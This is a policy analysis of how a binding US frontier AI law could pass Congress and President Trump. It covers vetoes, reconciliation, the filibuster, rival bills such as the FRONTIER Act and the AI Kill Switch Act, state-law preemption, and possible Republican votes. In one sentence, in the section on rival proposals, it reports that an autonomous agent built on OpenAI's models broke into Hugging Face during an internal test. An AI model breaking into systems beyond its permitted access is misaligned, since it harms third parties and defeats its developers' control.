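Presidents who faced a hostile Congress had their vetoes overridden more often. Nixon, Ford and George H. W. Bush were Republicans who faced Democratic majorities in both chambers throughout their terms. They returned 103 vetoed bills, and Congress overrode 20 of those vetoes, or 19%. Ford accounts for 12 of the overrides and Bush for only one, so 19% is a rough guide at best. Today's Republicans are also more cohesive than those of the 1970s.

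Both percentages apply only to bills that Congress passed and the president vetoed. They leave out bills that sponsors dropped because they expected a veto and bills that a president signed because he expected Congress to override a veto. Brady and Volden describe how Bush's 1988 campaign endorsed a higher minimum wage partly because Congress might have had the votes to override him, and supporting it gave him a say in the amount.

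Congress overrode one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes, that of the annual defense authorization bill. One of his objections was that the bill left in place the legal shield for internet companies. The Senate completed the override on January 1, 2021, by 81 to 13. AI provisions in a defense bill could benefit from the same reluctance to let the bill fail, but at the time of the 2021 vote Trump had lost reelection and had less than three weeks left in office.

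Support for a bill can also shrink after a veto. In January 2026, the House failed to override Trump's vetoes of two minor local bills, although both had passed Congress without recorded opposition. Some Republicans who would vote for an AI bill while Trump is silent would probably vote to sustain his veto, so the number of cosponsors overstates the votes for an override.

If Congress is in session, a bill that Trump neither signs nor vetoes becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays. If Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents him from returning the bill, the unsigned bill dies, and Congress cannot override this "pocket veto." A bill passed in the last days of 2028 could die this way, so its supporters would do better to send it to him earlier.

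### What budget reconciliation could carry

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by simple majority. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution directing committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts. The resolution doesn't go to the president. The committees then write the bill, and the minority can't filibuster it because Senate rules limit debate.

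In the model's terms, the majority gets to choose the 51st senator as the pivotal voter instead of the 60th, and Democrats have five votes to spare. The USC Bedrosian Center's *Bedrosian Center, Jenkins convene national scholars for 'Pivotal Politics' symposium* describes a paper on this idea by Molly Reynolds of Brookings, "What if you Could Pick the Pivot?"

The Byrd rule limits what such a bill can contain. Any senator can object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its policy effect. The rule also bars provisions outside the jurisdiction of the committee that wrote them and provisions that would add to deficits after the years the budget covers. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on each objection. Unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule, a successful objection removes the provision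 and leaves the rest of the bill intact.

The Senate parliamentarian can rule a provision out of a reconciliation bill even if it has a large budget effect. In 2021, Senator Bernie Sanders argued that a $15 minimum wage belonged in such a bill as an economic measure. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that it would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years. The parliamentarian ruled it out, as Truthout's *Van Hollen Says Democrats Must Pursue Filibuster Reform to Raise Minimum Wage* recounts. A safety duty on a handful of AI companies would affect the budget far less.

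The table applies the rule to the parts of a typical frontier AI bill. The parliamentarian decides case by case, so these are predictions.

| Provision | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on frontier developers' revenue or computing | Stays | It raises revenue directly |
| Money for a federal office that tests models | Stays | It is federal spending |
| Registration fee | Uncertain | The fee raises money, but a ban on operating without registration is policy |
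| Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Comes out | They barely affect the federal budget |
| Fines for breaking those duties | Comes out | The revenue is incidental to the duty |
| Authority to halt | Comes out | Its purpose is to control models |
| Preemption of state AI laws | Comes out, unless tied to federal money | A direct ban on state laws is policy |

In 2025, House Republicans tried to use reconciliation to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Senate Republicans rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money, and the parliamentarian allowed that version under the Byrd rule. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it, so the provision failed for lack of support.

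Democrats could also try using a tax in a reconciliation bill. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which passed through reconciliation, put a charge on excess methane from oil and gas facilities and exempted some that complied with federal methane rules. A comparable AI law could tax large developers and exempt those that passed an outside safety audit. It might survive the Byrd rule, and it would give companies a strong reason to get audited. It would still fall just short of a binding frontier AI statute, because a company could lawfully skip the audit and pay the tax.

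Reconciliation can therefore raise money for AI oversight but probably can't create the duties that regulators would enforce. The president can also veto a reconciliation bill. Schumer said Democrats would consider a partisan one, but Trump would be expected to veto it, according to Jewish Insider's *Schumer handily defeats Van Hollen in Senate majority leader race* (2026). AI provisions would also compete with the party's main promises for space in the bill. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) reports that Democrats plan early votes to reverse Medicaid cuts and restore health insurance tax credits, both of which suit reconciliation much better.

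### The dispute over the filibuster

Senate Democrats could also remove the 60-vote requirement through the "nuclear option," in which a simple majority sets a precedent that overrides the old practice. Democrats did this for most nominees in 2013, and Republicans extended it to Supreme Court nominees in 2017.

On December 1, 2026, Chuck Schumer of New York defeated Chris Van Hollen of Maryland by 38 votes to 12 in the contest to lead the new Democratic majority in the Senate. The other six Democrats did not vote or chose someone else, according to Scripps News' *Senate Democrats stick with Schumer despite leadership challenge*. Van Hollen's platform included limits on AI and data centers, as CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen* reports.

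The Senate Democratic leadership election was not a clear vote on the filibuster. Van Hollen wanted to end the 60-vote rule but said the final decision wasn't his, according to News From The States' *Running for US Senate leader, Van Hollen backs ending filibuster* (2026). In a letter to colleagues, he urged them to seek four Republican votes first and to discuss how much obstruction would justify changing the rule. Schumer has not committed either way since winning, according to Mesa's *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (2026). He promised only that Democrats would discuss the matter at length.

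Democrats need 51 votes to change the rule, because a 50–50 tie would go to the Republican vice president. They can therefore lose five of their 56 senators, and at least three have spoken in favor of keeping it:

- Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats, opposes repeal, as Vespa noted in *We Forgot This Senator Supports the Filibuster* (2026).
- Fetterman called for abolition in his 2022 campaign but reversed himself in a Washington Post op-ed in July 2026, which Cole describes in *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster*.
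- Roy Cooper, the senator-elect from North Carolina, said he supports it "right now because it protects us from bad legislation."

The evidence on Cooper is thin because Townhall's *We All Know Dems Want to Nuke This Procedural Hurdle From Orbit* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative site, quotes him from a post on X. He also said "right now," so his answer could be different in 2029.

Two more Democrats are doubtful votes for abolishing the filibuster outright. Andy Kim of New Jersey calls a rules change a potential "double-edged sword" and wants to try other routes first. Josh Turek, the senator-elect from Iowa, opposes full elimination but favors a "talking filibuster," which would make opponents keep speaking on the floor. If all five voted no, one more defection would defeat abolition.

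Other Democrats want to act on the filibuster sooner. Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era* (2026) quotes James Talarico, the senator-elect from Texas, calling it a "Jim Crow relic." Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts would bring popular anticorruption bills to the floor and change the rules if Republicans blocked them.

The argument for abolishing the filibuster before 2029 is partly about public blame. Common Dreams' *After Blue Tsunami, It's Time for Democrats to Destroy the Senate Filibuster* argues that Congress should send bills to Trump so that he must sign or veto them in public. Under the present rule, many of those bills would fail in the Senate, and The New Republic warns that voters would blame Democrats. The magazine also argues that abolition would produce more compromise, since minority senators who couldn't block a bill would have a reason to bargain over its contents.

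The argument against ending the filibuster is that Democrats would gain little at first, because a veto would still stop most of their partisan bills, while a future Republican majority would inherit the new rule. According to LegBranch's *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock*, some majority senators also fear becoming the deciding vote on controversial bills. Democrats still have uses for the filibuster themselves. Before taking over the majority, their leaders considered using it to block spending on the Iran war, according to The New York Sun's *As Debate Intensifies Around Scrapping Filibuster, Democrats Weigh Its Use*.

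A narrower proposal might matter more for AI. In October 2026, Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, released a rules package that would let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority and keep the 60-vote threshold for other bills. It would also cut debate after cloture from 30 hours to 12. Mesa reports that the package needs 67 votes and that its sponsors want a vote before Daines retires in January. The AI bills most likely to pass already have sponsors from both parties, so under the package they could pass without a fourth Republican senator, provided its definition of "bipartisan" required fewer than four.

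### What abolition would change

The model's invented numbers illustrate why the president matters more than the Senate rule. Only the president changes in this example, while the median senator still wants a 7, the 60th senator accepts up to 6, and the 67th accepts up to 2.

| What the president wants | Strictest bill he would sign | Strictest law with the 60-vote rule | Strictest law without it |
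|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2, by override | 2, by override |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

Abolishing the filibuster matters only in the third row, where the president would sign a stricter bill than the 60th senator would accept. In the first two rows it makes no difference, because the 60th senator would accept any bill strict enough to reach the president's limit.

Abolishing the filibuster would help only a bill that has 50 to 59 Senate supporters and that the president would accept (with 50, it would also need the vice president's vote). A bill with 60 votes can already overcome a filibuster, and if Trump vetoed a bill with fewer than 60, it would be at least eight votes short of the 67 needed to override him.

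Few frontier AI bills are likely to fall in that range before 2029. If Trump endorsed a bill that nearly all Democrats backed, he could probably bring four Republican senators with him. A bill with substantial Republican support that divides Democrats, such as one that preempts strong state laws, is more plausible. It might win 30 Republicans and 25 Democrats, but the Democrats who opposed it would have little reason to change the rules to pass it.

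Suppose there is a 10% chance that Democrats abolish the filibuster before 2029, and a 5% chance that a frontier AI bill has Trump's consent and a House majority but the votes of only 50 to 59 senators. If these events are independent, abolition adds half a percentage point to the probability of a statute (0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005). Doubling both guesses would raise that to only two points.

If Democrats won the presidency and kept both chambers, the veto would no longer be an obstacle from January 2029, provided the new president favored AI rules. The 60-vote rule would then be the main limit on a strict bill. Abolishing that rule would give the deciding vote to a Democratic senator instead of a Republican one. Fifty senators would be enough to abolish it, because a Democratic vice president could break a tie.

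Recent majorities have failed to take that step even when they also held the White House. In January 2022, Schumer forced a vote on a talking filibuster for voting rights legislation, which failed with 48 senators in favor after Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema sided with Republicans. In 2026, Trump pressed Senate Republicans to end the filibuster to pass an elections bill, but their leader, John Thune, said he didn't have the votes. Manchin and Sinema have since left the Senate, which makes reform more plausible in 2029, but King, Fetterman and Cooper may oppose it instead.

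A Democratic majority in 2029 would probably change the filibuster rule to pass voting rights or minimum wage legislation. An AI bill could then pass the Senate with only 50 Democratic votes and the vice president's, but a later Republican government could repeal the law just as easily.

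## Which frontier AI bills are on offer, and what divides their supporters?

Several bills in the 119th Congress would put binding duties on frontier developers, and most have sponsors from both parties. Their supporters largely agree on safety plans, outside testing and incident reports, but disagree over whether federal law should override state law. Technology companies want one national rule, while many Democrats and some Republican state legislators want to keep stricter state laws. A bill needs votes from both camps in 2027–2028, and changing its wording to satisfy one camp can lose votes from the other.

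### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most detailed of these bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead its six sponsors. The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties increase with company size. The table summarizes the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives.

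| Who | Duties | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents to Commerce within 72 hours, and to law enforcement within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation per day |
| Large developers | All of the above, plus a public safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and registration | $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for registration |
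| Very large developers | All of the above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier | $1 million per violation per day |
| Any developer under an emergency order | Suspend or restrict the model | $10 million per violation per day |

The yearly audit only checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The bill would therefore give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. It would also require very large developers to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

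The bill treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. On a simple reading, a model that would bring $100 billion in benefits but carry a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. This standard is generous to companies with valuable products, and it requires verifiers to estimate quantities that nobody can measure well.

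Verifiers would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe its planned fixes, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether they are enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce for a possible emergency order. A company would face fines for failing to hire a verifier, open its records or answer a report. The bill contains no specific fine for rejecting the verifier's advice, although Commerce could write rules requiring corrective action.

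A reluctant administration could weaken these provisions. The duty to hire a verifier starts a year after Commerce licenses the first one able to do the work, so the department could delay it indefinitely by licensing none. State attorneys general who opt in would provide a partial safeguard, because they would receive incident reports and could sue to collect the federal penalties. But a lawsuit by the U.S. Attorney General over the same violations would block or suspend the states' suits.

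Emergency orders under section 8 would also cover later models trained largely on the original model's outputs. Commerce would have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger was too imminent. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until Commerce issued a final one.

Section 8 would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies that fear improvised federal orders might value that protection, so it gives negotiators something to offer industry besides a ban on state rules.

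That ban, in Section 9(b), would prevent states from adopting or enforcing rules that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases of AI.

It is unclear whether "new" spares duties that states imposed before the federal law, although Rep. Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at existing statutes. The ban on state incident-reporting requirements is broader than the federal duty that would replace them. Only frontier developers would report to Commerce, but the ban covers incidents "involving an AI model" at any company that builds or owns one. Read literally, it could stop a state from requiring reports from a smaller developer that has no federal duty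 to report.

### From the June draft to the November outline

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026. The draft's frontier rules applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and required an audit every six months. The main duties on developers and the freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The duties were not very controversial because they largely copied recent state laws, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

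The controversial freeze covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, whether or not they concerned catastrophic risk. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters, and the AFL-CIO labor federation and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge among the critics of its preemption. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had worked with Obernolte on an earlier AI task force, joined the other co-chairs of a House AI commission in rejecting the draft as a basis for talks.

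The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills for different committees and introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. They narrowed preemption to the three catastrophic-risk subjects and dropped the three-year expiry. The narrower clause would probably spare some laws that the draft would have displaced. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office had said the draft would reach California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The July clause covers training disclosures only if they relate to catastrophic risk.

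That change won over Public Knowledge, which now supports the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. It did not attract more original sponsors; the same three Republicans and three Democrats who backed the June draft introduced the July bill. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, called the bill "not perfect" but said Congress needed one that could pass (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

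On November 19, after Democrats won the House, Trahan released an outline of a different version. It would widen the incident-reporting rules and replace the ban on state rules with floor preemption, which overrides weaker state laws but keeps stricter ones. Developers would also have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to create new models with few people involved, and have that work audited. Obernolte has not signed on. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

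Obernolte still wants to pass the bill he introduced in the summer. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that in late November he hoped the House would approve it before the new Congress begins on January 3. Trahan now has less reason to accept the July compromise, because her party will control the agenda from January.

### The rival proposals

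Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A system offered to others must also have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

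The bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It might not have applied to that break-in, which began in an internal test with an unreleased model, because the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The FRONTIER Act's rules on loss of control do cover unreleased models.

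Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want much stricter limits. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, until a federal review process is running. Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task.

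Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill for the most advanced AI models. It would create a duty of care, requiring companies to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when they design their products. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though that decision could be challenged in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these terms from a September Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

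Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced an older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deploying them. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

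| Proposal | Main duties | Enforcer | State law | Sponsors or negotiators | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports, compliance with emergency orders | Commerce; federal and state attorneys general | Bars state rules in three areas; Trahan would keep stricter ones | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut down, incident reports within 15 days, compliance with shutdown orders | Homeland Security | Lieu opposes a federal ceiling | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | House committee |
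| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause above 10^25 operations, permanent ban on superintelligence | New federal review process, criminal penalties | No override reported | 1 independent, 1 Democrat | Committees in both chambers |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care, possible block on release | Not settled | Overrides state AI laws | 2 Republicans, 1 Democrat | No published text |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Federal testing before deployment | Energy | No override | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | Senate committee |

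The FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act and the Sanders–Casar bill would all count as binding statutes with authority to halt. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would also count as binding, because no company could deploy a covered model without joining the testing program. But a company could still release its model after a bad result, so the bill lacks authority to halt.

The Senate draft could end up in either group, or it could fail to count as a binding frontier statute. If it kept the power to block a release, it would include authority to halt. If negotiators dropped that power, the draft would still count if a federal agency could enforce its duty of care with fines. If they left the duty of care to private lawsuits, the draft would be a liability law and would not count.

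Two other Senate proposals are less focused on frontier safety or less developed. Republican Marsha Blackburn's draft would put a duty of care on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. It also includes rules on copyright, digital replicas and AI-related layoffs (Roll Call, 2026), so it could attract opponents who have no objection to frontier safety rules. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has a framework that has not yet been turned into a bill.

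### The 99–1 vote and later attempts at preemption

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, but opposition to preemption was weaker than that margin suggests. Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, had agreed with Blackburn on a five-year version with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. Blackburn abandoned the deal shortly before the vote, and Cruz then voted to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

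The moratorium also offered its opponents little in return, because it would have restricted state laws without putting any federal safety duty on developers. The vote to remove it is strong evidence that the Senate will not pass preemption alone, but senators who voted for removal could still accept preemption as part of a law with real duties.

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when Trump and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise pushed to add a ban on state AI rules to the annual defense bill, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). The final bill left the ban out. Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws in December and sent Congress a legislative framework in March 2026.

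The later proposals from Congress paired limits on state law with duties on developers. They came from Obernolte and Trahan in June and July and from the Senate negotiators in September. These drafts come closer to a deal because each side would get something it wants.

### What each side wants from state law

Technology companies say that differing state rules raise their costs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses adopt AI.

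Few of those laws concern catastrophic risk from frontier models, so the July bill would leave most of the alleged patchwork in place. Trahan's office published praise for the bill from nine organizations, but CCIA was not among them. Industry may want much broader preemption in exchange for supporting federal duties, but broadening the preemption clause would bring back the objections to the June draft.

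Opponents of preemption do not trust Congress to keep its rules up to date. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into "a federal ceiling," according to Roll Call (2026). His group ran an ad campaign against the idea in Trahan's home state. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that AFL-CIO President Liz Shuler also opposed restricting states' power to act.

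Some Republican state legislators have similar objections. Texas State Senator Angela Paxton told NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that she would like a strong federal law but wants states to keep their authority until one exists. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative and former Google employee, said his AI bill never got a vote after the White House sent a one-line memo calling it unfixable.

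Fiefia's position suggests a possible compromise. At a panel in December, he said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines while states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety online. The July bill divides authority in almost the same way. Yet he also plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, which would require safety protocols and incident reports, two subjects that section 9(b) would take away from states. He also objected to three years of preemption, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That objection applies to the June draft, because the July bill has no expiry date.

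If Congress passes nothing, state laws that companies dislike stay in force and states can add more. This gives opponents of preemption a strong bargaining position, which the November elections strengthened. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. More states may now pass strict AI laws, which would make a national rule more valuable to companies and Democrats less willing to give up state authority.

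How much opponents of preemption would lose depends on how strict the federal law is. Suppose the strictest state law rates a 5 on a strictness scale from 0 to 10. A federal law at 3 that overrode all state rules would reduce protection in that state from 5 to 3. A federal law at 6 would increase protection, and the state would lose only the freedom to go above 6 later. At the December panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and let ordinary legal rules settle any direct conflicts. That would remove much of the present disagreement, though not the part about future laws.

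### Votes under full, three-year and floor preemption

The table compares three forms of preemption in a bill that also puts duties on developers. The last column gives one possible combination of votes for cloture in a Senate with 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans.

| Form | Stricter state laws | Likely to gain | Likely to lose | One route to 60 senators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full preemption | Displaced with no end date | Industry groups and Republicans who want one standard | Most Democrats, unions, many safety groups and some defenders of state authority | 44 Republicans, 16 Democrats |
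| Three-year preemption | Displaced until the clause expires | Some Democrats who would reject a permanent ban | Firms that want lasting certainty, and opponents of any ban | 30 Republicans, 30 Democrats |
| Floor preemption | Remain in force | Most Democrats and some defenders of state authority | Industry groups and Republicans who want one standard | 56 Democrats, 4 Republicans |

Full preemption would have the most difficulty passing the House. Even with every Republican vote, such a bill would need 43 to 45 Democrats to reach 218, and Democratic leaders could refuse to schedule it. Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat from January, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. Full preemption over a narrow set of subjects has better prospects, since three Democrats sponsored the July bill.

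Narrowing the scope of preemption seems to have won over more critics than limiting its duration. Carson, Shuler and Lieu all rejected the June draft even though its preemption would have lasted only three years. Public Knowledge changed its position after the sponsors narrowed the clause in July, although they had also removed the time limit. One group's decision is limited evidence, but it suggests that negotiators should settle which state laws they want to displace before deciding for how long.

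An expiry date could still help if it applied to both the federal duties and the preemption of state rules, as in the June draft. A law signed in December 2027 would lapse in December 2030, under the president and Congress elected in 2028. Companies would then lose their protection from state rules and safety advocates would lose the federal duties, so both would have a reason to negotiate a renewal. If only the duties expired, companies could wait for them to lapse and keep the preemption.

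Floor preemption needs the fewest votes from the other party, but it gives companies the least, because they would have to follow the federal law and every stricter state law. Erin Houchin of Indiana, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, supported the June draft because she wanted to avoid "a patchwork of fifty different state laws," which floor preemption could still allow. Her vote and Obernolte's may therefore depend on the clause that Trahan wants to replace. The Senate votes would have to come from Republicans who care more about catastrophic risk or state authority than about a single standard.

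Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that a floor also leaves unresolved who decides whether a state law is more protective. Suppose federal law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while a state gives them 15 days but requires reports on many more kinds of incidents. The state law is weaker on timing but stronger on coverage. If courts compare whole statutes, one of these protections might disappear. If they compare each requirement, companies would have to follow the stricter parts of both laws. Congress could reduce that burden by letting one report satisfy both governments, which would give industry some of the consistency it wants without weakening state law.

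### Which committee would write the law

The department that would enforce a bill helps determine which committees handle it. The Commerce Department would enforce the FRONTIER Act, which went mainly to House Energy and Commerce, with a secondary referral to the Science Committee. Homeland Security would enforce the Kill Switch Act, which went to the committee that oversees that department. A bill combining the two would probably need cooperation from all three chairs, and each might prefer to give the new power to a department their own committee oversees.

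Obernolte and Trahan split up the Great American AI Act because it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. A separate frontier bill can move faster, and the Speaker can set a deadline for a secondary committee, as the referral language on LegiScan allows for the FRONTIER Act. But a separate bill also loses the package's popular provisions, such as workforce training, that might have brought in more votes.

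House Democrats have considered a select committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined to rule one out in October. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against it to protect their own authority, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. A select committee could hold hearings and resolve differences between rival drafts, but the regular committees would still have to approve any bill unless the House gave the select committee power to write legislation.

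Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until the new Congress begins in January, when a Democrat will take over and Thune will lose control of the Senate schedule. Before the August recess, Cruz canceled a committee vote on AI legislation to concentrate on child safety. Cruz and Thune will still matter to a bill based on their September talks, because Democrats need four Republican votes to end a filibuster. Chris Van Hollen's proposal for a joint House–Senate committee on AI has lost its strongest advocate for now, because Van Hollen failed to become Senate leader, and Schumer has not said whether he supports it.

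### Floor action and the end of the 119th Congress

Frontier AI bills have made little progress on the floor. In September 2026, the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, sponsored by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. This is weak evidence of how many senators oppose such rules, because one senator can stop a bill if its sponsor asks to pass it by unanimous consent.

In the House, eleven bills from the Great American AI package cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet," Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September. He thought disclosure and outside auditing could move quickly because both large developers and safety advocates supported them. Obernolte hoped at the time for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a combined package.

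The Senate has moved faster on data centers. On November 9, it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits and energy costs, with protections for electricity customers (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The vote shows that both parties can cooperate on a problem AI has made worse, but the bill imposes no safety duties on frontier developers.

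Obernolte and Lieu both want to pass their bills before the current Congress ends on January 3. Unfinished bills expire then, so sponsors will have to recruit cosponsors again and committees vote again, even on the eleven bills they have already approved.

House Democrats may then have two competing drafts. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, while Lieu is preparing a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Both want to preserve stricter state laws. If they combine their bills early in 2027, the House could pass the result without Republican votes. Neither has yet identified four Republican senators who would support it.

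## Would enough Republicans and President Trump accept a statute?

Enough Republican senators would probably accept a disclosure law if it settled the dispute over state rules. Four have sponsored or helped negotiate binding duties for AI developers, and Democrats need four to end a filibuster if all their own senators vote together. But no single bill has the support of all four, and there is less support for giving the government authority to halt a model. Trump would probably veto a strict Democratic bill but might sign a modest one that Republican leaders helped write, especially if it built on the voluntary accord he signed with AI companies in September 2026.

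### Four possible votes in the Senate

Josh Hawley of Missouri is the Republican most likely to support a statute. In September, he and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). He also has an argument that might appeal to the White House. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it."

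A second Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to install a way for people to shut a system down (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). This duty is weaker than a government power to order a shutdown, but it would still be binding.

The other two are John Thune and Ted Cruz, who have held talks with Amy Klobuchar on a duty of care. Thune was interested before this year's alarm, and he and Klobuchar got a related bill through committee in the previous Congress. In September he called their new draft the "right approach" but wasn't sure it would gain support. After the election, Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

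On September 29, Cruz blocked a request by Democrat Mark Warner of Virginia to pass an AI bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards, and it would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and to Commerce, wanted a role for "independent judges," and said federal standards had to address the patchwork of state laws.

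| Senator | Binding rule backed or under negotiation | Position on state law | Next election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley | Federal testing before deployment | His bill leaves state laws alone | 2030 |
| Kennedy | A built-in way to shut systems down | No condition reported | 2028 |
| Cruz | Duty of care, possible block on release | Wants federal law to override state AI laws | 2030 |
| Thune | Duty of care, possible block on release | Negotiating a draft that overrides state AI laws | 2028 |

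Sponsors of a disclosure bill that left stricter state laws standing could expect votes from Hawley and perhaps Kennedy, but would need two more Republicans. A bill that displaced some state laws could add Cruz and Thune, but its sponsors would need another Republican to replace each Democrat they lost.

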